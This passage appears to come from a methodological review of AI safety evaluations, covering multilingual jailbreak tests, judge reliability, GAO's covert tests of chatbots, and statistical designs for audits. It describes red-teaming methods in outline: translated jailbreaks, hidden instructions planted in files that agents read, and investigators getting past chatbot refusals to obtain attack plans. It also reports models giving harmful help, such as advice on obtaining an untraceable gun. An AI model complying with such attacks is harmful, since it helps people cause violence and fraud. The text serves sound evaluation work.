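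To measure this problem, the institutes looked at prompts whose labels differed between English and another language. They attributed more than 80% of these mismatches to real differences in the content of the responses. So if 15% of prompts had mismatched labels, annotators would account for the mismatch in fewer than 3% of prompts, and for less than 3 points of the gap. In the Korean jailbreaking tests, another 19 mismatches came from differences in labelling. All 19 counted as successful attacks only in Korean, so they would have added almost 4 points to the gap.

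The analysis can't show that language caused the remaining mismatches, because two English runs of the same prompt can also differ in content. In Cantonese, most mismatches came from content, but the Cantonese response was the only acceptable one about as often as the English response was. Random variation between runs would produce this pattern, and so would an effect of language that helps on some prompts and hurts on others. The institutes would have to run each prompt several times in both languages to tell these explanations apart.

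The testers repeated some tests, with three runs in English and two in Japanese, and judged the results consistent enough to annotate only one run. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the exercise, adds that the preliminary tests also included Chinese and checked whether the overall results were consistent. Overall results can be stable even when many individual labels change between runs. In cybersecurity tests carried out alongside the exercise, the network made ten attempts at each task. The language tests probably had fewer repeats because people had to read every response.

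Japan and Australia also reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems with the same settings. These reruns can show whether the results depend on Singapore's computers. They can't reveal a bad translation, because they use the same prompts, and they provide little evidence about low-resource languages, which have less training text. Zhang, Patel and colleagues ran each prompt ten times in ten languages for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026). They found that responses varied most between runs in low-resource languages, so a single run is least reliable in these languages, where the joint exercise did not repeat its tests.

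The prompts also differed between languages. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds more innocent. Many Telugu prompts were translated from English versions that had been translated from Japanese. Cantonese had no jailbreaking prompts, so its overall score can't be compared with the scores of languages that had them. The exercise's report notes that it may have left languages with partial translations out of its headline figures.

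A model's poor grasp of a language can also make it look safer. In a French test, an attack required a model to decode a hidden question about a subject it had been told to avoid. The model decoded the question incorrectly, and the response counted as acceptable. Many Telugu responses were harmless only because they were irrelevant to the prompt. One model also answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its results mostly measure the safety of its English responses to Telugu prompts.

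### How well one judge worked across languages

The judge and the human annotators disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, they disagreed in 5% of cases or fewer. The most common cause was that the judge often accepted responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

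Japan's institute published detailed counts for 400 prompts with each model.

| Japanese responses | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable responses the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable responses the judge missed | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable responses the judge wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals the judge did not recognize | 85 | 74 |

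An auditor who relied on the judge alone would have reported failure rates of 10% and 3% instead of 20% and 7.5%. But most of the disagreements in these counts were about refusals and didn't change the failure rate. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on whether a response was acceptable 97% of the time and disagreed more often about refusals. A single disagreement rate therefore doesn't show how much a judge would distort the safety result.

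The Japanese annotators could see the judge's label and the model's name while they worked. This may have drawn their labels towards the judge's, so independent annotators might have disagreed with the judge more often. It could also help explain why they never overruled the judge's label of "unacceptable".

### A second exercise with agents

The same network then tested AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes tests covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Two models acted as agents, and two others served as judges.

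Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others asked for something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data. In a third group, a careless agent could cause harm, for example by posting a list of messages without noticing that one contained a password.

The design corrected several weaknesses of the first exercise. It used two judges instead of one, and annotators recorded separately whether each output was understandable, in the right language and free of invented details. The institutes also wrote the simulated tools by hand. Some of the original benchmarks had used a language model to imitate the tools, which would have made results vary from run to run and languages harder to compare.

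An agent passed a harmful task only if it clearly refused, so nonsense no longer counted as safe. It failed an innocent task if it refused to help. Annotators could mark a case "NA" when a technical failure made it impossible to judge, but these cases still counted in the pass rate's denominator. Poor language skills can therefore now lower a safety score, whereas previously they could raise it.

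Two of the earlier problems remained. The annotators could still see the judges' verdicts, and the test was small, with 79 fraud tasks and 79 leakage tasks. If agents pass about half of the tasks, running all 158 once in each language can reveal only differences larger than about 11 percentage points between two languages.

### Translated prompts and local ones

Bad translations can distort the results of a test that uses translated prompts. Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a public set of 315 harmful English prompts with translations into nine languages. Native speakers checked the 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found problems in 11%. One translation turned a request to hot-wire a car into a request to warm it up.

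Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was in one language than expected for that model and language. But bad translations were overrepresented among the most extreme cases. An auditor can therefore probably trust an average from a set with a few translation errors, but should check the translation before reporting that a model fails on a particular prompt in one language.

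Even a perfect translation of an English benchmark tests only for the dangers its authors thought of. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that translated benchmarks miss harms rooted in local culture. In one of their examples, a model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of language from that of local content. The researchers, from Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, wrote 670 harmful prompts in four versions, combining English or Korean text with American or Korean people, places and institutions. Another 565 prompts had no local content, so they had only an English and a Korean version. The researchers tested 14 models and scored the harm in each response from 0 to 100.

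Contrary to the researchers' expectations, switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, and switching from American to Korean content lowered it by about 4. The direction of the effect varied between individual cases. Claude Opus 4.5 gave detailed help with getting an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused the same request about the Korean city of Incheon. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea.

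Much of the average effect came from how the team had written the prompts. Experts had refined the English versions against mostly American models, using role-play and other tricks that may not survive translation. When Lee and colleagues removed the tricks and made each request in one or two plain sentences, the average difference between English and Korean almost disappeared. The five closed models still complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, but the five international open models complied 6 points more often. An auditor who translates jailbreaks polished in English could therefore wrongly conclude that a model is safer in the other language.

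These local versions were still adaptations of existing prompts. Lee and colleagues point to another Korean benchmark, CAGE, in which culturally adapted prompts produced more unsafe responses than direct translations. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared how models represent prompts internally. Literal and localized prompts in the same language had similar representations, but neither was closely connected to the patterns associated with safety in English. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that adapting the content does not remove the effect of the language, so an auditor should vary both content and language.

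The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives similar advice in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks. Tests for these dangers are especially concentrated in English, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The brief recommends having native speakers with technical expertise write the prompts, validating judges separately in each language, and reporting results for each language instead of one overall score.

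The brief also gives a reason to test dangerous capabilities in other languages even if a model's refusals work equally well in all of them. Some technical knowledge is mainly available in languages other than English, so an English test could underestimate what a model can help someone do. The brief presents this as a possibility and gives no measurements.

### Whether recent models have closed the gap

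The models in the joint exercise are old, and developers may have fixed the problem since. Lemofouet and colleagues reported that in 2023, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. If newer models are equally safe in every language, testing only in English would matter much less.

Lee and colleagues tested this by running the MultiJail prompts on 13 more recent models. On average, 24.5% of responses were unsafe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The difference was not statistically significant, but the average combines very different models.

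| Model | Unsafe rate in low-resource languages minus rate in high-resource languages |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.8 points |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 9.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4 points |

The last three models account for almost all of the average gap. For the other ten, it is close to zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is within 1 point, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8.

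In some recent models, the gap has reversed. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, collecting 1.9 million responses to the MultiJail prompts. Of these configurations, 22 had their highest failure rate in English. Many of the 22 are the same model at different temperatures, and 16 are Grok. Across all the Grok configurations, 22.0% of English responses were unsafe, compared with 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstanding did not explain the difference, because only 2.2% of Grok's responses showed signs of it. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese.

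The 2026 data therefore support the claim that the gap has disappeared for some leading closed models, at least for simple harmful requests. They don't support it for open models in general. They also don't show that the closed models are equally safe on locally written prompts, because both studies used translations of the same English set. That set has been public for years, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that translated benchmarks can leak into training data along with the English originals. Developers may therefore have reduced the gap more on these prompts than on others.

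One multilingual test can't establish how language affects even a single model's safety. Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points less safe in low-resource languages on MultiJail, but its harm score was 28 points lower in Korean than in English on the elaborate prompts of ROK-FORTRESS. An English-only audit would overestimate how often Grok fails in Bengali and underestimate how often Llama 3.1 8B fails in low-resource languages, and the auditor could not determine the direction of the error from the English results alone.

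## What published audits disclose and what their designs support

### How often researchers report repeats and uncertainty

Readers can allow for a single run or a single rater only if the auditor reports it. Anand surveyed how often researchers report such details when they compare AI systems by an automated judge's scores. Anand fixed five search queries before reading any papers, and they returned 628 papers from 2024 to 2026 on the preprint server arXiv. Anand drew 320 of them at random, and a language model successfully coded 312. Of these, 227 contained such a comparison.

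| What the paper reports | Papers out of 227 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 207 | 91.2% |
| Number of test items | 159 | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 104 | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 88 | 38.8% |
| Whether the researchers repeated the evaluation | 45 | 19.8% |
| Control for the order in which the judge saw the responses | 36 | 15.9% |

Anand reports 227 papers in the text but 92 in the caption of the table with these percentages. The percentages fit only 227, since 45 out of 227 is 19.8% and no whole number out of 92 gives that result. The 92 probably comes from an earlier draw of 120 papers, for which Anand reports 20.7% for repeats and 45.7% for uncertainty. Those percentages match 19 and 42 papers out of 92.

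The coding model had to quote its evidence from each paper or answer that the paper did not state the detail. It estimated that 15% of papers stated whether the evaluation was repeated. A second model, from a different family, estimated 29%, and the two often disagreed on individual papers (kappa = 0.47). To find out which estimate was closer, a person coded 30 papers without seeing either model's answers. The person found five papers that stated this and the first model found six, with one disagreement between them. This supports the first model's coding, although five out of 30 on its own is compatible with anything from 7% to 34%.

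The share of papers whose researchers repeated a test to measure random variation is probably below one in five, because the coding also counted repeated calls that only reversed the order of two responses, though some researchers may have repeated tests without reporting it. The figure for uncertainty is less firm. Anand's abstract gives a range of 46% to 67%, so whether it is "fewer than half" depends on the coding. Most importantly, these are research papers that compare systems, and the rates for safety audits could be higher or lower.

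Anand also checked whether reported differences are large enough for the tests to detect. Seventeen papers reported an improvement on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on a 0-to-5 scale. Anand estimates that a test with one judge and all 80 questions can only detect differences of at least 0.54 points, and all 17 improvements were smaller. Some may still be real. The threshold would also be lower with a panel of current judges, because Anand derived it from the nine-judge panel that included a deliberately weak judge.

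The improvement exceeded the MT-Bench threshold in 14 of the 35 papers (40%) that named the judge and gave the number of items, compared with six of the other 25 (24%). Papers that disclosed more therefore seemed to make better-supported claims. Anand considers this contrast trustworthy, but the p-value is about 0.2, so chance could easily explain it.

### Where noise and bias enter safety research

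Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, examine research on jailbreaks and the defences against them. They argue that noise and bias enter when researchers choose prompts, run attacks and score responses, and that the combined effect can make fair comparison impossible.

Public sets of harmful prompts usually contain 100 to 500 items, and some researchers use only 40 or 50 of them, often without explaining how they chose. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. If the prompts are drawn at random and run once each, this interval already includes random variation between runs, although Beyer and colleagues say that variation makes the uncertainty larger. They are right that the interval doesn't account for real requests that differ from the benchmark's, and most public prompts are short,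 repetitive and in English.

Small technical choices can affect results as much as the sample does. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several setups that a careful researcher might choose. They varied the chat template (the markup that identifies the user's text), the numerical precision and the filter on allowed tokens. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt. Two research groups could therefore report quite different rates for the same attack on the same model without either making an obvious mistake.

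Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT, on about 5.3 million responses. The resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. Without human labels, readers can't tell which judge is wrong. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence, which is enough to expose a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time but too few to measure an error rate of 2% or 3%. Like Miller, they also advise against relying on greedy decoding, which they describe as the usual practice.

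Beyer and colleagues also present arguments against their own position. Small prompt sets let researchers with little computing power test ideas quickly, and 50 prompts can be enough to reveal a large effect. They also point out that research on image generation advanced rapidly even though its standard measures often disagreed with human perception. These are good arguments for exploratory research, where other groups will eventually discover that a method doesn't work, but they are less help to a developer or regulator who has to decide about one model now.

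### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested whether commercial chatbots would help plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms as of April 2026. GAO dated the report October 16 and released it publicly on November 18.

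GAO chose two scenarios with the help of experts, a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and labeled the results A to D so readers can't tell which chatbot produced which plan. All four chatbots produced a detailed plan in less than 12 hours. Each chatbot's safeguards activated at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them every time. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

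This is strong evidence that each of the four chatbots can fail. The main weakness of such a claim is that a response may look dangerous but be useless in practice, and the expert checks deal with this.

The tests don't show how often the chatbots fail. The investigators kept working on each chatbot until they had a plan, so a count of their prompts would mostly reflect their skill and patience. The results also don't show how reliably someone could repeat the exercise. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success probability as low as 5%. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

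Readers can't use the results to rank the chatbots either, even if they know which one is which. All four ended with the same outcome, and each faced only one scenario. Random assignment prevented GAO from choosing which chatbot got the easier scenario, but it couldn't make the scenarios equally difficult. Both chatbots in the bombing scenario proposed an exact date and time, while one in the grid scenario proposed only a season. That difference could come from the chatbots or from the scenarios. To tell which, GAO would have had to try both scenarios on every chatbot, preferably several times and with different investigators.

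According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the companies objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a person with a search engine could have found the same material. That is a fair objection to any claim about how much the chatbots add to the danger, but the safeguards failed whether or not the information was available elsewhere. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said GAO had used a paid US account, which has different moderation rules. If so, the result for Grok might not hold for free accounts. The companies also said they had strengthened their safeguards since the tests in May, but the published results can't show whether those changes worked.

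Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, quotes GAO's conclusion that misuse of the technology "represents a growing risk". One round of tests can show that a risk exists, but to show that it is growing, GAO would need results from at least two points in time or evidence of another kind.

### One annotator and selective retries

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT would help with tasks such as tracking individuals or monitoring protesters. Half of the 110 prompts were direct requests, and half were written in the style of known jailbreaks. Hussain sent each prompt in a new session on the public website, without logging in, and one person labeled every response.

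If a direct request didn't produce substantive help, Hussain resent it once with a fixed prefix. The jailbreak-style prompts had this prefix from the start, and Hussain sent them only once.

| Prompts | Tries per prompt | Prompts that produced substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| 55 direct requests | One, without the prefix | 33 (60.0%) |
| The same 55 direct requests | A second, with the prefix, only after an unsuccessful first try | 41 (74.5%) |
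| 55 jailbreak-style prompts | One, with the prefix | 40 (72.7%) |

Retrying only the unsuccessful prompts can raise the total but never lower it. The 74.5% is the share of requests that succeeded at least once in up to two tries, not ChatGPT's success rate with or without the prefix. Hussain never sent the other 33 requests with the prefix, and some might have failed with it. If Hussain had used the prefix on all 55, the success rate could have been anywhere from 14.5% (only the eight new successes) to 74.5%.

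The eight extra successes don't show that the prefix works, because the second try was also a new run. If every direct request had a 60% chance of success on every run, resending the failed requests without the prefix would have raised the total to about 84%, more than Hussain observed. If each request always got the same kind of response, all eight would be due to the prefix. Hussain could have distinguished these cases by sending the same 22 requests again without the prefix.

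The first-try results are also weak evidence that the two kinds of prompt differ in how often they succeed. Hussain concludes that jailbreak-style prompts increased compliance, but the difference between 40 and 33 successes has a p-value of about 0.16. The two sets of prompts also asked for different things, and Hussain had kept the jailbreak strategies that worked in a pilot test on ChatGPT. However, Hussain describes the paper as an exploratory study of what ChatGPT can produce and warns that the prompts are not a representative sample.

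Two automated judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, also each labeled the 110 responses twice, once with an instruction to count help that followed a stated refusal and once without it. They agreed with the human annotator on 84.5% to 95.5% of responses. For Claude, the published counts imply a kappa of about 0.85 to 0.90.

The judges are most useful for showing that the total depends little on that one annotator's reading of the rule. The annotator counted 73 responses (66.4%) as substantive help. Claude's labels imply 76 or 78, depending on the instruction. The HarmBench classifier, which Hussain ran separately, gave a share of 61.5%. All these figures support the conclusion that ChatGPT often helped with the requests in this set.

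The judges applied a definition that Hussain had written, so agreement with them doesn't replace a second human expert. Many of the requests also have legitimate uses. A design for a large network of cameras could serve an airport or a secret police force, and another expert might not count providing one as a failure. Claude's agreement is weaker evidence than GPT-5's because Claude had helped to write the prompts, as Hussain acknowledges. Every label, human or automated, refers to the same single response, so the judges add no information about how ChatGPT would have answered on another run.

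### What a ranking of 20 models covers

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) was designed to compare models. Contreras wrote ten safety policies, on subjects such as self-harm, privacy and misinformation, and used the tool Aymara AI to generate 25 English prompts for each. Twenty commercial models answered every prompt once in May and June 2025, with default settings in nearly every case. The proprietary AI model that generated the prompts also scored the responses.

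Claude Haiku 3.5 ranked first, with 86.2% of its responses safe on average across the ten subjects, and Cohere's Command R ranked last with 52.4%. That gap of 34 points is about eight standard errors, too large to be due to chance on these prompts. The top six models scored between 83.1% and 86.2%, which is too close to rank them with confidence. With one run of 226 prompts, two models at that level would have to differ by about 6.6 points for an ordinary statistical test to distinguish them.

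Contreras's own statistical test found no significant difference between any two models, even the first and the last. The test treated each model's ten subject scores as a random sample. These scores varied widely, mainly because some subjects were hard for every model. The average score was 95.7% for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. But all the models answered the same prompts, so subject difficulty should cancel out in a comparison between two models.

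The published statistics are enough to remove the average difference between subjects, which cuts the unexplained standard deviation from about 25 points to 13 and the smallest gap that passes the same kind of test from about 40 points to 21. By this rough calculation, the best models are safer than the worst on subjects like these, although the top six still can't be separated. Contreras attributes the lack of significant differences to having only ten scores per model. More subjects would help, but so would a better analysis of the existing data.

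The scorer's errors are a smaller problem for the ranking than for the rates. One person labeled 226 of the responses without seeing the scorer's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 93% of them (kappa 0.85). The scorer caught 91% of the unsafe responses and, judging by the other published figures, wrongly flagged about 6% of the safe ones. Correcting for these errors would raise Claude Haiku 3.5's score to about 91% and lower Command R's to about 51%. The ranking would stay the same as long as the scorer's error rates are the same for every model, but the human check included only about 11 responses per model, far too few to test whether they are.

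Contreras had already removed 24 of the 250 prompts because the scorer treated similar responses to them inconsistently. Removing some of them was reasonable, such as a prompt in the copyright category that requested the text of *War and Peace*, which has long been out of copyright. But removing ambiguous prompts before the human check makes the scorer look more reliable than it would be on a full set of new prompts.

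The ranking therefore covers how well 20 models from mid-2025 followed one company's ten policies in English. The low scores for privacy and impersonation partly reflect the policy, which counts imitating a public figure without consent as a violation. Contreras notes that developers may regard such imitation as satire and allow it on purpose. Contreras also warns that the results may not hold in other languages. In the multilingual tests described in the previous section, some models failed more often in English and others less often, so a ranking could change with the language.

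### Details that outsiders can't check

Auditors sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. GAO withheld its methods and the identity of each chatbot to avoid helping attackers. Contreras kept most of the prompts private so that developers couldn't train their models on them. Both decisions make it harder for a second auditor to repeat the test, but an auditor can still publish the number of prompts, the number of runs and the margin of error.

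Other details are missing because the auditor never had them. ChatGPT's public website doesn't show the exact model version or the temperature, so Hussain could report only the dates of the tests. If another auditor got a different result a month later, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the model had changed or the responses had varied between runs. Hussain asks developers to disclose the model version and temperature.

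Developers have this information about their own models, but their reports don't always give readers enough of it to interpret a result. Even when a report includes the number of attempts, it may give a range as wide as the 5 to 30 in Google's Gemini report. At the 95% confidence level, thirty failed attempts at a challenge rule out a success probability above about 10%, while five rule out only probabilities above about 45%. Readers therefore need the number of attempts for each unsolved challenge.

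## Designing an audit with repeated runs, several raters and several languages

An auditor should decide what the audit is meant to show before choosing the number of prompts, runs and raters. Showing that a model can fail takes only one unsafe response and a second reader who confirms that it is unsafe, so the auditor can spend the rest of the budget looking for that response. Estimating a failure rate takes more planning, because extra prompts, runs and raters each reduce a different part of the error.

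### Dividing a budget of 6,000 ratings

Suppose an auditor can afford 6,000 ratings, where one rating is one person's label on one response. At a minute each, this is 100 hours of work. The auditor draws n prompts at random from a large pool, runs each one K times and has J raters label every response, so n × K × J = 6,000. Adding raters to the earlier formula for prompts and runs gives the error variance of the overall failure rate:

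0.03/n + 0.04/(nK) + 0.0009/J + 0.01/(nKJ)

The four variances are assumptions for this example:

- 0.03 is the variance between prompts.
- 0.04 is the variance between runs of the same prompt.
- 0.0009 is the variance in rater severity. Its square root is 0.03, so raters' flag rates typically differ from the average by 3 percentage points.
- 0.01 is the remainder, such as a rater's momentary slips.

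Variances of this size fit a model whose responses raters flag about 9% of the time.

| Prompts × runs × raters | Responses to generate | Standard error | Share of error variance due to rater severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 × 1 × 1 | 6,000 | 3.0 points | 99% |
| 500 × 4 × 3 | 2,000 | 2.0 points | 79% |
| 1,000 × 1 × 6 | 1,000 | 1.5 points | 68% |

The design with the most prompts has the largest error because nearly all of that error comes from one person's strictness. The textbook formula for a percentage doesn't account for differences between raters, so this auditor would report 9% plus or minus 0.7 points, when the correct margin is 5.9 points.

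Extra runs barely improve the precision of the average here. With 500 prompts and three raters, one run per prompt would give a standard error of 2.1 points and require 1,500 ratings. Four runs would require four times as many ratings and lower the error only to 2.0 points. Adding raters helps up to about nine, but nine raters with 667 prompts give an error of 1.4 points, barely better than six raters.

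An auditor with 6,000 suitable prompts can lower the standard error further, to 1.3 points, by dividing the prompts among six raters, so that each labels 1,000 responses and no response gets two labels. But the auditor then can't measure how often two raters agree on the same response.

### When repeated runs are worth the money

Repeated runs help an auditor identify prompts that fail only some of the time. One run per prompt can't do this, even if six raters agree on every label. With four runs, a prompt that fails 20% of the time has a 59% chance of producing both safe and unsafe responses. For a prompt that fails 5% of the time, the chance is only 19%.

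An auditor can answer both questions reasonably well with the same 6,000 ratings by running 300 prompts 20 times each and dividing the prompts among six raters, with one label per response. The standard error of the average is 1.6 points, close to that of the best design in the table. A prompt that fails 20% of the time now has a 99% chance of producing mixed results, and one that fails 5% of the time has a 64% chance. All 20 responses to a prompt should go to the same rater, because a difference in strictness between two raters could otherwise look like a flip.

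This design covers fewer prompts, so it is more likely to miss a kind of request the model fails on. It also works less well if a rater's strictness varies by topic. A rater who is strict only about fraud adds an error that more runs of the same fraud prompts can't reduce, and the budget formula doesn't include that error.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

If raters' flag rates typically differ from the average by 1 point instead of 3, all three designs in the table have a standard error of about 1 point. The auditor then has little reason to hire six raters. A pilot can help the auditor choose a design, but a pilot with a few raters gives only a rough estimate of how much raters differ.

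*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example of how rough such an estimate can be. The paper teaches researchers to use generalizability theory, the method behind the single-judge ceiling, when language models grade learners' English. Kishore simulated scores from three judges for 120 responses, with four wordings of the same rubric and five repeat calls for each judge. The estimated variance in judge severity was 0.077, but its 95% interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136.

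The simulation also shows that agreement between repeat calls to one judge can overstate reliability. Krippendorff's alpha between repeat calls ranged from 0.91 to 0.94, but when Kishore counted differences between judges and rubric wordings as error, the reliability of a single score was only 0.74. Five calls to the same judge with the same wording raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two judges and two wordings raised it to 0.88. These figures depend on variances that Kishore chose, so they don't measure real judges. In Anand's data from real judges, though, adding judges also worked better than repeating calls.

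An auditor can avoid much of this error by making a narrower claim. If the claim is only about how three particular judges score the responses, differences between those judges and others no longer matter. Reliability in Kishore's largest single-call design then rises from 0.93 to 0.98. In the budget example, the single-rater design has a standard error of only 0.4 points when it is used to estimate what that rater would flag, but the auditor must then report the result as the rate under one person's standard.

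No audit design removes a bias that all the judges share. Kishore built a preference for longer responses into every simulated judge, and the usual measures of reliability and agreement with people did not reveal it. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared response length with the gap between judge and human scores. A safety auditor can check in the same way for bias related to length, language or the presence of a warning.

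### Using the same raters for two models

A rater's general strictness cancels in a comparison if the same person labels both models' responses. Suppose the auditor splits the 6,000 ratings equally between two models and sends each the same 3,000 prompts once. The difference between the two failure rates has a standard error of at most about 0.7 points if one rater labels everything, and about 4.3 points if a different person labels each model's responses.

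If raters' preferences for one model's style typically shift the measured difference between two models by 2 points, the standard error with one rater can't fall below 2 points, however many prompts the auditor adds. With four raters, this part of the error falls to 1 point. The auditor can divide the prompts among the raters, as long as each rater labels both models' responses to each assigned prompt without knowing which model wrote which.

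### Mixed models for a wider population of prompts

The budget formula gives one margin of error for the whole audit. A statistical model that uses every label can also estimate how much prompts differ and which ones cause the most failures. Keller and colleagues explain one such method in NIST AI 800-3 (February 2026).

The right margin of error depends on whether the auditor wants the rate for a fixed benchmark or for the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for the wider population. As NIST explains, these intervals are too wide for the fixed benchmark, because the formula treats differences between questions as error even though the questions will not change.

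The method that Keller and colleagues explain is a generalized linear mixed model. For a safety audit, a simple version works like this:

1. Treat each run of prompt i as a weighted coin toss with failure probability p_i.
2. Convert p_i to log odds, ln(p_i / (1 − p_i)). Log odds can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.
3. Write the log odds as a + b_i, where a is the value for a typical prompt and b_i is how far prompt i departs from it.
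4. Assume that the b_i values follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation s.
5. Find the values of a and s that make the observed labels most probable.
6. Average the failure probability over the whole bell curve to estimate the rate for the wider population.

The last step makes a large difference when failures are rare. If a is −4 and s is 2, a typical prompt fails 1.8% of the time, but the average failure rate is 6.8%, because a minority of prompts fail far more often. An auditor who converted a directly into a percentage would report about a quarter of the true average.

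Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three public benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the mixed model gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods but with narrower intervals. The mixed model also distinguished two kinds of failure. One group of models averaged about 83% both at reading simple tables and at judging logical arguments. On the table task, results tended to be consistent for each question and varied more between questions, while on the logic task they varied more between runs of the same question. Models with the same average can therefore need different fixes, as with the hypothetical models A and B.

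The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions. Model A always fails on five prompts and never on the other 95, a pattern that a bell curve describes poorly. NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions, but an audit with three failures provides little data for a check. With no failures, the fifth step doesn't work, because lowering a always makes the labels more probable. The rule of three is more useful in that case. If the auditor wrote the prompts by hand, no statistical model can make them a random sample of what users ask.

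### Small samples and HiBayES

When each test is expensive, an auditor may have only ten prompts per topic. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and software from the UK AI Security Institute for such cases, including tests with fewer than 20 data points. Its model is similar to the one above but has more levels, with runs grouped by prompt, prompts by topic and topics by broader domain.

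HiBayES is Bayesian. The auditor starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate is before the test, and updates it with the data to get a posterior, which describes how plausible each rate is afterwards. The auditor can then use the posterior to calculate the probability that the failure rate exceeds a given limit. For example, after zero failures in 100 independent runs, an auditor who began by treating all failure rates as equally plausible would put the chance that the true rate exceeds 3% at about 4.6%.

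Partial pooling stabilises estimates from small samples by combining each topic's results with those from other topics. Suppose that results on other topics suggest a failure rate of about 10% for a new one, and that this estimate is given the same weight as 20 prompts, equivalent to 2 failures in 20. The auditor then tests ten prompts on each of two new topics and finds no failures on one and three on the other. The raw failure rates are 0% and 30%, while the pooled estimates are 2/30 and 5/30, or about 7% and 17%.

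Pooling makes the auditor less likely to overreact to a few lucky or unlucky responses, but it can also hide a high failure rate on the topic that matters most. If the model fails on 30% of self-harm requests, the pooled estimate of 17% is too low because the other topics are safer. An auditor should therefore publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates and retest any topic with a high raw rate.

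In one of Luettgau and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items correctly. A plain average over all items gives 78%, mainly because there are more reasoning items. HiBayES estimates overall performance at about 66%. A simple average of the two domain scores gives the same figure, so the main advantage of HiBayES is that it estimates the uncertainty. Whether the domains deserve equal weight depends on how people use the system.

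The priors in these examples would be a poor fit for many safety audits. They centre overall performance on 50% and put about 95% of the weight between roughly 10% and 90%. A failure rate of 1% is about four standard deviations from that centre, so with little data the estimate of it would be much too high. The priors also assume that domains differ very little, and ten prompts are too few to override that assumption, though thousands of coding and reasoning items can. Luettgau and colleagues recommend stating the prior and checking what results it implies before seeing the data. A safety auditor should also show how the answer changes under a different prior.

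They also treat two models' performance as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky because a very small test produces a wide interval, which can easily contain the narrow interval from a large test. The auditor would then call the two models equally safe because one had hardly been tested. It is better to decide in advance what range of differences is too small to matter, then check whether the whole interval for the difference falls within that range.

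### A second rater for part of the data

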